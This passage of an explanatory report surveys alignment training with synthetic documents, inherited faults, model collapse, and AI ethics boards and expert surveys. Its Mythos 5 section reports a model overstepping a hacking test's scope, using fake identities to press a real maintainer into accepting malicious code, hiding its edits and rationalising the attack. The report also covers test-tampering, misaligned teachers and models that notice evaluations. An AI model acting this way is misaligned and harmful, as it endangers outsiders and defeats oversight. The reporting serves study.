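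On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three copies ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller than in the original study. In more realistic conversations, documents with bad examples improved behaviour about as much as documents with good ones. On tests in which the model acted as an agent, neither set made a significant difference on average. The researchers suggest that the documents may have made AI alignment a more prominent topic for the model, however the AIs in them behaved. They tried only one kind of document, so documents about a constitution might still do better.

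*Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock et al., 2026) tested whether documents can teach a model a rule that no fine-tuning example demonstrates. In the study's invented world, an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading runs, and a charter with seven clauses determines which crew should get each run, regardless of cost. The models trained on documents about all seven clauses, then on examples that demonstrated only five.

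Every model learned the five demonstrated clauses perfectly, with or without the documents. For the two clauses that were not demonstrated, the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in the largest model, which has about 110 billion weights, and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. Few people would rely on a safety rule that a model follows only half the time. The improvement shrank when the researchers removed worked examples of the two clauses from the documents, leaving only descriptions. In a separate experiment with an invented programming language, compliance with undemonstrated rules declined during fine-tuning.

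Variety in the training data seems to help. Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of software tools and more complex instructions to chats meant to teach harmlessness. The tools weren't useful in any of the chats, but the model's behaviour in the blackmail, sabotage and framing scenarios improved slightly faster during training, a statistically significant difference. The result fits their diagnosis that Claude 4 was trained on too narrow a range of situations.

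### What survives later training

After developers train a model to behave well, they usually train it further to write code, solve mathematical problems and finish long tasks. This may weaken the effects of the earlier training.

Kutasov and colleagues put four versions of a small Claude model through reinforcement learning, three of which had already trained on constitutional documents. They report that those three kept their advantage to the end. However, the reinforcement learning rewarded harmlessness, so it pushed the models in the same direction as the documents. The experiment doesn't show what happens when later training pushes in the opposite direction.

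Baines and colleagues tested that in their trading world. They trained a model on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest crew. When the two choices later differed, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning, but replaced 2% of the examples with ones in which the dispatcher broke the charter to save money. These 164 replacements contained well under 100,000 tokens, but the model now followed the charter only 13% of the time.

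The result is less surprising than it sounds. Only 2% of the examples distinguished between the two motives, and all of them favoured money. The other 8,028 fitted both motives, so they taught the model nothing about which should prevail. In a more balanced test, with 10% of the examples favouring each side and the rest ambiguous, the motives taught by the documents still weakened.

The experiment has other limitations. The trading task is simple and artificial, the researchers tested only a few families of models, and they mostly trained one model per condition, so chance could account for some differences. They based their method on public descriptions and expect that leading companies have better methods. A commercial model therefore probably wouldn't show the same fall from 90% to 13%, but the warning about conflicting examples may still apply.

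A third possibility is that later training is unrelated to the earlier lesson. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) chose concern for animals as a value that ordinary safety training neither teaches nor opposes. A small model trained on documents scored 77% on their test of compassionate reasoning, and one trained on questions and answers scored 40%. After training on 5,000 examples of unrelated instructions, the models scored 52.2% and 51.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Format alone may not explain the original gap, because the documents contained about 27 times as many relevant tokens as the questions and answers.

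| Later training | Study | What remained of the documents' effect |
|---|---|---|
| Exercises that reward harmlessness | Kutasov and colleagues | The advantage persisted |
| General conversations, some about safety | Tice and colleagues | 9% misaligned choices, against 34% without the documents |
| Mathematics, coding and reasoning | OpenAI | Small differences on similar questions, none on average in agent tests |
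| Unrelated instructions | Brazilek and Tidmarsh | The lead over question-and-answer training disappeared |
| Ambiguous examples, 2% of them contradictory | Baines and colleagues | Rule-following fell from 90% to 13% |

The models, amounts of synthetic data and tests differ too much for a precise comparison, but the documents' effects seem to last when later training supports them and to weaken when it contradicts them. Later training on unrelated material has mixed results, which may depend on factors such as the order of the training stages. For example, Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained a model on some of their documents after it had already learned to follow instructions, whereas Tice and colleagues trained theirs from scratch.

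Commercial training could well contain contradictory examples that nobody intended. For example, if a coding exercise rewards a model whenever the tests pass, the model can earn the reward by tampering with the tests. Kutasov and colleagues say that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat in exercises that encourage it.

Asking the model about its values may not reveal the damage. In Baines and colleagues' experiment, the model that now mostly chose the cheapest crew described and endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as the model that followed the charter.

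### Claude Mythos 5 and the software maintainer

A similar gap between a model's statements and its actions appeared in the hacking test that AISI ran on Claude Mythos 5 in July 2026. Anthropic describes the task as a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model also had access to the real internet.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) attributes 17 of the 19 out-of-scope actions it found to Mythos 5. In the worst case, the model tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI discovered what was happening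 because the model had used Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic.

AISI accepts some of the blame. Nobody had told the model not to use the internet in this way, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task look impossible without going out of bounds. But the model also misbehaved in runs where it had the instructions it needed.

During the attack, Mythos 5 called its targets "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested whether this mistaken belief explained its conduct. They took the model's summary of its work from just before it submitted the malicious code, added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person who was not involved in the test, and let the model continue in a simulation. Separately, they asked it whether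 the attack would be harmful and out of scope.

With about four additions to the information about the target, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it kept attacking in every run the researchers observed, even with all 16 additions. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

The researchers call this motivated reasoning. For example, Mythos 5 often argued that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, although many human programmers use such files. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. They suspect the cause is training that rewards finishing tasks, but they had no access to the training details and describe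 their evidence as indirect.

Other models also behaved this way. In 100 other simulated hacking challenges, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and four other models in 0.3–8%. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. Newer Claude models behaved much better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected more often that they were in an alignment test, so their better behavior may not carry over to real use. GPT-6 Astra usually stated that the results it was getting were fabricated, which makes its 32% hard to interpret.

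How much the incident counts against synthetic data depends on how Anthropic trained Mythos 5. Kutasov and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that Anthropic had applied their techniques to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. Mythos 5 may well be among them, but that statement doesn't establish which documents or conversations the model was trained on, how many there were or what training followed. Nobody has compared Mythos 5 with a copy trained without synthetic data, which might have behaved even worse, so the incident can't show how much effect the method had. If Mythos 5 did have this training, the incident shows that it wasn't sufficient, but Kutasov and colleagues had never claimed that it was.

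Li and colleagues' experiments offer a little hope that motivated reasoning can be reduced. Some of their models reinterpreted their own safety rules to justify harmful actions. One model did this 20% of the time when its specification contained only rules, 12% when the rules were more detailed and 2% when the specification explained the reasons for them. The experiments used fictional office dilemmas, and nobody knows whether the same explanations would restrain a far more capable model in the middle of a long hacking task.

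### Faults inherited from the teacher

A developer can read AI-written training text and delete anything objectionable, but the text may still pass on faults. In subliminal learning, a model acquires another model's traits by training on output unrelated to them. In the original experiments, a teacher model with a preference for owls generated sequences of numbers, and a student model trained on those numbers developed the same preference. Students also became misaligned after training on numbers, code or mathematical reasoning from a misaligned teacher, even though the researchers had filtered the data.

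In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) separated the teacher's influence from that of the text. In one experiment, the student wrote all the text itself, and the teacher supplied only the probability it would have given each token. The student still became misaligned, and more strongly than when it trained on text the teacher had written. The choice of text affected how much misalignment passed to the student, and the teacher determined which kinds of task were most affected. Developers therefore need to check the teacher as well as the text.

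In these experiments, researchers deliberately made the teachers misaligned, and each student started from the same model as its teacher. In the original 2025 study, Alex Cloud and colleagues found no transfer when teacher and student came from different base models. That result does not rule out transfer when a model writes its own training data, as Claude Sonnet 4 did in the difficult-advice experiments. Kutasov and colleagues rejected the more capable Claude Opus 4 as a teacher because it was more prone to blackmail and similar behaviour.

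Good behaviour also generalises beyond the training examples. Askin and colleagues took models they had made misaligned with one kind of bad example, such as harmful medical advice, and retrained them on good examples. Almost any one kind of good example restored good behaviour generally, even when its topic and task differed from those of the bad examples. Training with an aligned teacher model had the same effect.

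A benign teacher model can also produce poor training data. Brazilek and Tidmarsh had three models write documents from the same templates. The student trained on text from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 46.7% on the compassion test, compared with 37.3% for Grok-4-Fast and 38.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5. With only one student per teacher, the ranking is uncertain. The model that selects the examples matters as well. Kutasov and colleagues got worse results when they filtered their test-like transcripts with the model Anthropic used to score replies in reinforcement learning than when they used a language model instructed to look for misconduct. They think the scoring model was poor at recognising proper behaviour in such situations.

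### Model collapse

Faults in synthetic text can also accumulate when each generation of models trains on the output of the one before. The resulting gradual loss of variety and accuracy is called model collapse. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated it in *Nature* in 2024 with language models and simpler statistical models. Unusual material disappeared first, and later generations produced increasingly distorted output.

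A simple calculation shows why rare cases are the first to disappear. Suppose that one document in 1,000 describes a rare emergency, and that a model reproduces the frequencies in its training data perfectly. If it writes 1,000 new documents, the chance that none describes the emergency is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. A successor trained only on those documents would then have no example of the emergency to learn from. If every generation is trained only on 1,000 documents written by the one before, the emergency has a 73% chance of vanishing within five generations, even if no model makes a mistake. Errors by real models can add to the loss.

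Keeping some of the original data can reduce or prevent collapse. In Shumailov and colleagues' experiments, retaining a tenth of it made the deterioration much milder. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in 2024 that collapse didn't occur when they added each generation's output to the human-written data instead of replacing it. The safety experiments above mostly resemble this safer approach. Tice and colleagues' synthetic documents were about 1% of the training text, and Baines and colleagues mixed theirs with an equal amount of ordinary pretraining data. Collapse is a greater danger for a company that lets each model write most of its successor's safety data, because the rare situations that make such data valuable are the most likely to disappear from it.

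### Under-represented groups and privacy

Some developers use synthetic data to balance a data set that has few examples from certain groups of people. A hospital with 10,000 photographs of skin disease on light skin but only 100 on dark skin might use an image generator to produce more images of disease on dark skin. Ira Ktena and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2024 that adding synthetic images made diagnosis more accurate for under-represented groups, in tests on skin photographs, chest X-rays and tissue slides. But a generator can't supply a symptom that is missing from its training data, and 9,900 variations on 100 patients are much less useful than images of 9,900 new patients. Balancing can also distort predictions. Ruben van den Goorbergh and colleagues found in 2022 that adding synthetic cases of a rare outcome made medical models overestimate patients' risk without making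 them better at telling high-risk patients from low-risk ones. A doctor who relied on such a model might treat people who didn't need it.

Synthetic data can also replace private records. A hospital might train a generator on its patients' files and give researchers the invented records it produces. But if the generator has memorised an unusual patient's record, it may reproduce that record almost unchanged. Theresa Stadler and colleagues tested a range of generators in 2022 and found that the synthetic data either failed to prevent attackers from inferring private information or lost much of its usefulness. This trade-off was no better than with older methods of anonymising data, and it was harder to predict. Differential privacy can put a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record affects the output, but the random noise it adds tends to distort data about small groups the most.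 A hospital that strengthens its patients' privacy this way may therefore represent minorities less fairly.

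## Ethics review: what boards and panels can change

A hospital may have to choose between stronger privacy and more accurate predictions for small groups of patients. It can measure both, but deciding which matters more is a value judgement, and many organisations ask an ethics committee to help with such decisions. These committees have helped keep some risky products off the market for years. They have also given accurate warnings that nobody followed, and most have no power to enforce their advice.

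### Four forms of review

An internal committee consists of a company's own employees. Microsoft's Aether committee advises the company's leaders on AI, and Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council recommends whether work on a model should continue and under what conditions. Employees know what the company is planning and whom to ask about it, but their managers can also get rid of them. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, lost that job in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. (Google described the departure as a resignation.)

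An external advisory board brings in outsiders, usually for a few days a year. Axon, the American company that makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, had such a board with two official meetings a year. It paid members $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended. Outsiders can disagree with a company without risking their careers, but they mostly see what the company chooses to show them.

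Research ethics panels review proposed studies, mainly to protect the people who take part. In the United States these panels are called institutional review boards, and under federal rules they should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings. A panel can therefore approve a study of a face-recognition system because the volunteers are safe, without considering how the police might later use the system.

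A few bodies can block a release. OpenAI announced in 2024 that its Safety and Security Committee, made up of members of its board of directors, could delay a launch until the company dealt with the committee's safety concerns. Other bodies have narrower or less direct powers. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions on whether particular posts stay on Facebook and Instagram, but its advice on wider policy isn't binding. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the company's directors, who could stop a release.

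### What gives a board influence

A company that sets up an ethics board makes six choices that largely determine how much the board can change.

| Choice | Less influence | More influence |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Comments when the company asks | Reviews every product of a certain kind |
| Legal form | A committee the company can dissolve | A separate body with secure funding |
| Membership | The company appoints and removes members | Members serve fixed terms and choose their successors |
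| Information | Presentations by the company | Internal documents, talks with staff, outside audits |
| Binding power | Advice only | Rights in the company's charter or attached to its shares |
| Publicity | Confidential advice | Published advice, with the company's reply |

A board's mandate matters most at the start of a project, because the board can't object to a plan it never hears about. A board that sees the idea a year before launch can still change the design, while one that first sees the product a week before launch can ask for a delay.

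A board's legal form affects whether its members can safely make unpopular decisions. Meta pays money into a trust several years in advance, and the trust funds a separate company that contracts with the Oversight Board's members, so Meta can't easily cut their pay after a ruling it dislikes. But a contract may still offer weak protection, because a company that breaks one usually has to pay compensation rather than do what the board decided. Rights attached to shares are easier to enforce. Anthropic's trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect directors, but under the structure in the company's October 2026 filing to go public, a single share held through a company of the seven co-founders carries 50.1% of the vote on almost all other matters.

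Voting rules can prevent an ethics board from making a recommendation. In 2022, Axon's ethics board voted 8–4 against a proposed trial. If its rules had required a three-quarters majority for any recommendation, eight of 12 votes would not have been enough to make one.

Publicity partly makes up for a board's lack of legal power. Members who can't veto a product may still publish their objections or resign, and either may alarm customers, employees and shareholders. Nearly every choice that strengthens a board takes some control away from the company, which is probably why the strongest boards are the least common.

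### From a warning to less harm

An ethics board reduces harm only if four things happen: the issue reaches the board, the board sees the harm, the company follows its advice, and the resulting change reduces the harm. In the formula for harm prevented, the first two steps make up reach, the third is uptake, and the fourth is remedy. Even if each step succeeds 80% of the time when the earlier ones have succeeded, all four succeed only 41% of the time.

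Google announced the eight members of its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019 and dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met, so it had no chance to improve any product. Google had planned four meetings that year. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of a conservative think tank, over her remarks about transgender people and immigrants. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. A more careful choice of members might have saved the council, but a company that dropped it after nine days might not have given it much influence anyway.

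Researchers at the University of Zurich wanted to know whether AI-written comments could change people's minds on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with 3.8 million members where people invite others to argue against their opinions. In April 2024 the university's ethics committee called the study exceptionally challenging. It recommended that the researchers justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules, but the researchers remained responsible for the project.

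The researchers went ahead without telling the forum. Between November 2024 and March 2025, their accounts posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments, although the forum banned undisclosed AI content. In some comments, the AI posed as invented people, including a rape victim and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Another model guessed users' age, gender and politics from their past posts so that the comments could be tailored to them. According to the forum's moderators, the researchers added this personalisation without going back to the committee.

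The committee had seen much of the harm in the original plan, but it never considered the riskier version. The researchers argued that people would have reacted differently if they had known they were debating a machine, and that the public needed to know how persuasive such comments can be. Both arguments have some merit, but OpenAI has tested its models' persuasiveness with posts from the same forum by showing AI-written replies to human evaluators, without posting them on Reddit.

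After the moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, the researchers decided not to publish their results, and the committee planned a stricter review process. By then the researchers had deceived the forum's users. If the committee's advice had been binding, the study could not have run in this form.

### Axon and the Taser drone

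Axon's board changed the company's plans, at least for a time. In 2019 it persuaded Axon not to put face recognition on its body cameras. Nine members explained why they were leaving the board in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), where they also said they believed they had influenced Axon's decision to withdraw a tool for collecting data from social media.

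Members of Axon's ethics board resigned over a drone armed with a Taser. The board had considered the idea for more than a year, and in May 2022 a majority voted against even a small trial. Police in the trial would have used the drone only where it might spare an officer from firing a gun. Because Axon was free to ignore the vote, the board also set out the controls it would want if the trial went ahead.

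Later that month, a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a plan to install Taser drones in schools and other public places, where AI-powered surveillance would activate them. The board had never evaluated such a use, as its former members stress in the Policing Project's *ION Takeaways*. In The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023), the board's former chair, Barry Friedman, says he begged Smith to consult the board before announcing the plan, as its operating principles required.

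Nine of the board's 12 members resigned on 6 June. Axon said the same day that it was halting the project (Balsamo, 2022, *Company halts plans for Taser drone*). Others had also criticised the plan, but the timing suggests that the resignations influenced Axon more than the members' votes had.

Axon didn't give up on the idea. At a conference the following year, Smith announced partnerships with drone companies and demonstrated new drone technology, according to The Record's *Axon still wants to put Taser drones in your kid’s school*. Axon bought the Belgian drone maker Sky-Hero in July 2023, and told The Markup that September that it was still exploring a Taser drone but had none for sale. By then it had replaced the board with a council led by one of its own executive vice presidents. Axon's website had no reports from the new council, and the old board's reports were no longer there.

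A delay can still prevent harm by giving lawmakers and the public time to respond. No one can measure how much harm this delay prevented, because Axon had not shipped any Taser drones. The members' objections might also have led to deaths if Smith was right that such drones could replace police gunfire. Axon estimated that police could have used a drone instead of lethal force in 57% of fatal shootings, but it did not share the analysis behind that figure when The Markup asked.

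Axon followed the board's advice on face recognition for longer. In December 2025, the Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025) announced a limited trial, in partnership with Axon, of body cameras with the technology. The Daily Herald reported that Friedman thought the company was moving ahead without enough public debate, testing and expert scrutiny, while Smith called the trial "early-stage field research". Six years without the feature may have spared some people a false match. But police could still run images through other companies' software during that time, so the board probably reduced Axon's use of face recognition more than it reduced the harm from face recognition.

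### OpenAI's council and the erotic chatbot

A board's influence is hard to judge when the company does what both its advisers and other people wanted. OpenAI's plan for an erotic version of ChatGPT is an example.

In October 2025 OpenAI introduced a council of outside experts on mental health, child development and technology. According to the announcement, *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), members would advise the company, ask it questions and help define healthy interactions with AI. OpenAI added, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make." It had already consulted some members informally about parental controls. They helped it choose which controls to build first, and their feedback shaped the tone of the messages that tell parents a teenager may be in distress.

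Hours after OpenAI introduced the council, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. The announcement surprised Altman's staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which draws on reporting by the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI briefed the council on the plan, known as "adult mode", in January 2026. The members unanimously objected, but the company had already told them it would go ahead despite their concerns.

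Their main reasons were that erotic chats could make users emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find a way past the age check. One member said that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach", since some users had killed themselves after becoming attached to ChatGPT.

The warning about minors was well founded, because OpenAI's age-estimation system had at times classified about 12% of minors as adults. At that rate, about 12 million of the roughly 100 million minors using ChatGPT each week would have had access, although many would never have looked for erotica. OpenAI replied that its system met industry standards and that no such system could be foolproof, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. The company also planned to limit the launch to text.

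OpenAI kept working on adult mode after the January meeting. In early March it postponed the launch, saying that it wanted to focus on work that mattered to more users but still planned to release the feature. Later that month, it put the plan on hold indefinitely.

By then the plan had many other problems. Models trained on sexual material also described illegal acts such as incest, which were difficult to filter out. Some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside". The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) suggests that this objection may have been decisive. The company also faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. Business Today's *OpenAI shelves erotic chatbot plans indefinitely amid safety fears* (2026) quotes a former senior employee who left partly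 because of the plan, and notes that OpenAI was winding down other side projects, including its video app Sora. Adult mode still had no launch date in September, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

### What the council added

The outcome matched the council's advice, but that is weak evidence that the advice caused it. Before the January meeting, OpenAI had already delayed the launch from December 2025 to the first quarter of 2026. Press accounts of the final decision also differ. *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP, attributes the pushback to staff and investors and leaves out the council. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* lists the council's objection alongside theirs. Neither report gives evidence that the council changed anyone's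 mind at OpenAI.

The council's members may have persuaded OpenAI over time. When the company shelved the plan, it said it first wanted long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachments, which was close to the council's main concern. But OpenAI's own employees had also warned about compulsive use and chatbots displacing real relationships, so the company could have reached the same position without the council.

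The council more plausibly influenced OpenAI through publicity. The Wall Street Journal revealed the council's unanimous objection in March, after OpenAI had postponed the launch but before it shelved the plan. The phrase "sexy suicide coach" would probably have troubled any investor already worried about the company's reputation. If so, the council's advice might have had no effect had it stayed private.

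The council's counterfactual effect may have been small even if its advice was excellent. Suppose, using invented numbers, that staff, investors and technical problems each had an independent 50% chance of stopping adult mode. Together they would have stopped it 87.5% of the time. Adding a council with a 20% chance of stopping it would raise the total to 90%, a gain of 2.5 percentage points. Without those other obstacles, the council would have added 20 points. Advisers therefore add most when they notice a harm that staff and investors have missed or don't mind. In reality the obstacles weren't independent, and the council may have given nervous employees and investors a better argument.

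Comparing OpenAI's launch plans from just before and just after the January meeting would give better evidence of the council's influence. If a requirement to study emotional dependence first appeared a few days after the meeting, the council probably had an effect. Messages in which investors or managers cited the council would also help, as would separate interviews with the people who made the decision. The most useful evidence would be a record of many decisions showing how often OpenAI changed course when only the council objected, but no such record is public.

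From what is known, the council probably contributed something, but the plan would quite likely have stalled without it. The age check's high error rate was harder to dismiss than an expert's opinion. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) reported that measured failures also stopped the model's release that autumn.

How much harm was prevented is even less certain than how much credit the council deserves. Smaller companies already sell erotic chatbots, and some people who would have used adult mode will have gone to them instead. Some may have chosen a service with weaker safeguards than ChatGPT's.

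### Studies of many reviews

Individual cases attract attention because something went wrong, so they may give too gloomy a picture. Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review offers evidence from more ordinary projects. Michael Bernstein and colleagues designed it to cover a project's risks to society, which American institutional review boards leave out.

Researchers who apply for a grant from a participating programme write a statement about the harm their project might do and how they would reduce it. A panel of academics from several disciplines reads the statement and may ask for changes, sometimes in more than one round. The university releases the money only after the researchers complete this process, which gives the panel leverage while the project is still easy to change.

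In 2021, Bernstein and colleagues published an evaluation of the panel's first year, when it reviewed proposals to a large AI grant programme. Of the 26 researchers who answered the question, 58% felt that the review had influenced the design of their project (95% confidence interval 37% to 77%). All 26 were willing to go through it again. The panel most often raised possible harm to minority groups, the need to involve a wider range of people in the research, misuse of the results and unrepresentative data.

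These results are encouraging, but the 58% comes from researchers' own reports. "Influenced" could mean anything from a new sentence about privacy to a different experiment, and researchers who depend on a university for funding may be reluctant to criticize its procedures. The evaluation also had no comparison group and didn't measure harm. It is good evidence that early review tied to funding can change research plans, but it provides little evidence of how much the changes improved them.

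Review at AI conferences comes much later. In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest, required authors to discuss the wider effects of their work, and it rejected four of more than 9,000 submissions on ethical grounds. The next year, it made the statements optional and gave authors a checklist and ethics guidelines. David Liu and colleagues analysed 231 statements from that year and all the publicly available ethics reviews. The reviewers' recommendations included adding or removing material.

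By the time a paper reaches a conference, the researchers have usually collected their data and built their system. A reviewer can still get them to add a warning or withhold a data set, but can't go back and get the consent of the people in it. Rejection may discourage similar work, though four rejections in more than 9,000 submissions are a weak deterrent. But the review wasn't necessarily too lenient, since most machine learning papers may pose no serious ethical problem.

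Medicine has had ethics committees for much longer than AI research has. In 2011, Lura Abbott and Christine Grady reviewed 43 empirical studies of American institutional review boards. The studies showed that boards differed in how they interpreted the federal rules, how long they took and what they decided. The studies did not establish how effectively the boards protect people who take part in research, which Abbott and Grady named as a subject for further work.

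The benefits of ethics review are hard to measure, partly because nobody sees the injuries a committee has prevented. Researchers may also drop a dangerous idea because they expect a committee to reject it, which reduces harm without a review. But disagreement among boards is a warning sign, because if two boards read the same proposal and only one demands changes, at least one of them has probably missed a risk or caused a needless delay.

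Evidence from companies is weaker still. In *The AI ethics trust engine*, an IBM Institute for Business Value survey of 915 executives, 53% said the bodies governing AI ethics in their organisations were not effective. The survey records opinions, and IBM sells AI governance services. "Not effective" might mean that a committee let harmful products through, or that it was slow and hindered sales. IBM attributes the result to companies leaving ethics to a single department, a practice its services could help them change. In the same survey, 59% said their AI ethics efforts were showing results, such as greater customer trust or fewer complaints.

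One of IBM's examples is more informative than the percentages because it describes a review that changed a product in a way an outsider could check. At a financial services firm, a team reviewed a credit-scoring algorithm used to price loans. It asked why each of the 165 pieces of information the model used might be related to a person's ability to repay. The firm removed three of them because the team found no causal link. IBM doesn't report whether any borrower got a fairer price.

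### Ethics washing

Critics of corporate ethics boards often accuse companies of ethics washing, or using the language or institutions of ethics to look responsible without changing what they do. A company can appoint a board of experts, get good publicity for it, and ignore the board's advice when following it would be expensive. The board may even do harm if it persuades lawmakers that the company can regulate itself.

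OpenAI asked its council about adult mode after it had decided to go ahead. Axon announced drones for schools without consulting its ethics board, and then replaced the board with a council under one of its own executives. Ryan Calo, a law professor who served on Axon's board, told The Markup that ethics is good but "law needs to be a backstop", because ethical advice isn't binding and commercial pressure can easily override it.

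OpenAI's head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left in July 2026 after less than a year. *OpenAI head of ethics Chloé Bakalar departs after brief tenure* (Ramesh, 2026) reports that she had been the company's only dedicated ethicist and that it didn't plan to hire a direct replacement. OpenAI replied that ethics doesn't belong to a single person or team and that several research teams take it into account. If so, that would address IBM's complaint about isolated departments, but it would also make it harder for outsiders to find out who, if anyone, objected to a product.

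Defenders of advisory boards can answer that advice makes a harm harder to ignore. Once experts have warned a company in writing, it can no longer say that nobody foresaw the problem. If adult mode had launched and a user had died, the family's lawyers could have cited the January meeting as evidence that the company had been warned. Employees, journalists and shareholders can also quote a warning. After Axon's announcement, the Jubitz Family Foundation, a shareholder, proposed that the company stop developing Taser drones, and cited its failure to seek meaningful input from the board.

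An ethics board attracts a company by bringing good publicity, and its members have some power because they can end that publicity by resigning. Axon halted its drone on the day most of its board resigned, which suggests the board had some influence. But members can resign only once, and afterwards the company can appoint people who are less likely to object, or avoid asking for advice that it might later have to explain in court.

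Both sides are partly right, and which is closer to the truth depends largely on whether outsiders can find out what the advisers said. Former members of Axon's ethics board were free to publish their reasons, but the public learned of the OpenAI council's objection only because someone told a newspaper. Meta has promised to respond publicly to its Oversight Board's policy recommendations within 60 days. It can still refuse them, but the public can then see what it refused and judge its reasons.

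## How experts rank the methods

Researchers have asked experts what AI developers in general should do to make their systems safer. If the replies are read as a ranking of methods, third-party audits do very well and safety training does badly. Yet a group of experts convened by the research organisation RAND put mandatory audits among the least promising options. Most of this conflict comes from differences in what the researchers asked each group.

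### What an expert survey measures

An expert survey records what a chosen group believed when they answered. The experts may have said whether they approve of a method, how much good they expect it to do, or how likely they think a disaster is. Approval is the least useful of these for ranking. If 50 doctors agree that hospitals should have clean operating theatres and working smoke alarms, a hospital manager who can afford only one this year still doesn't know which would save more lives.

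Unlike an ordinary survey, which people answer once and alone, a Delphi study has several rounds. Experts usually give anonymous ratings with their reasons, read what the others wrote, and may then change their ratings (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*). Anonymity makes it easier for a junior researcher to contradict a famous professor. The later rounds also clear up disagreements that arose only because people understood a definition differently. But people may move towards the group's answer simply because it is the group's answer, so a narrower spread of ratings in the last round doesn't show that the experts are closer to the truth.

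### Fifty practices and hardly any disagreement

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler et al., 2023) reports a spring 2023 survey of experts on what "AGI labs" should do. AGI labs are companies, such as OpenAI, that aim to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Of the 92 experts invited, 51 replied. They rated up to 50 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), including one that labs should commission external red teams before deploying powerful models.

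Seven practices tied for first place, with agreement from 98% of respondents, or all but one of the 51. They were red teaming, third-party model audits, risk assessment before release, tests for dangerous capabilities, safety restrictions on use, monitoring of deployed systems, and internal review of research before publication. Their average scores were also close. Risk assessment and capability tests averaged 1.9, while audits, restrictions and red teaming averaged 1.8. That gap would close if five people moved from "somewhat agree" to "strongly agree".

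Respondents supported the other practices almost as strongly. On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with each practice, and only 4.5% of the 2,285 ratings were disagreements. Even the least popular idea, that labs should notify one another before releasing powerful models, had a positive average score of 0.4.

Schuett and colleagues suspect that abstract wording raised the level of agreement. One statement called for "appropriate safety restrictions", which it is hard to imagine anyone opposing. Respondents also had no budget to divide among the practices, so they could approve of all of them. If one practice would prevent 40% of a harm and another only 1%, and both were cheap, a sensible expert would agree that labs should adopt both, and each would score 98% despite the difference in effect. The typical respondent finished the survey in 11 minutes, or about 15 seconds per statement.

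Ethics boards weren't among the survey's 50 statements, so they have no rank. When the researchers asked what was missing, two people suggested some kind of internal review board, and one suggested independent advisory boards on safety and ethics.

Few of the experts surveyed objected to outside testing, which is useful for a regulator who expects opposition to know. About half of the respondents worked at the labs, and they agreed with the statements more than academics or people from civil society did. One reason may be that the researchers based some of the statements on what labs were already doing or had said they planned to do.

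### Twenty-seven measures against four risks

A survey published in November 2024, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, came much closer to a ranking. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues asked 76 experts whether each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four risks: disruption of critical sectors such as power or banking; damage to democratic processes; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) harms; and harmful bias. The experts then chose the ten measures they thought would work best in combination, which forced them to leave out the other 17.

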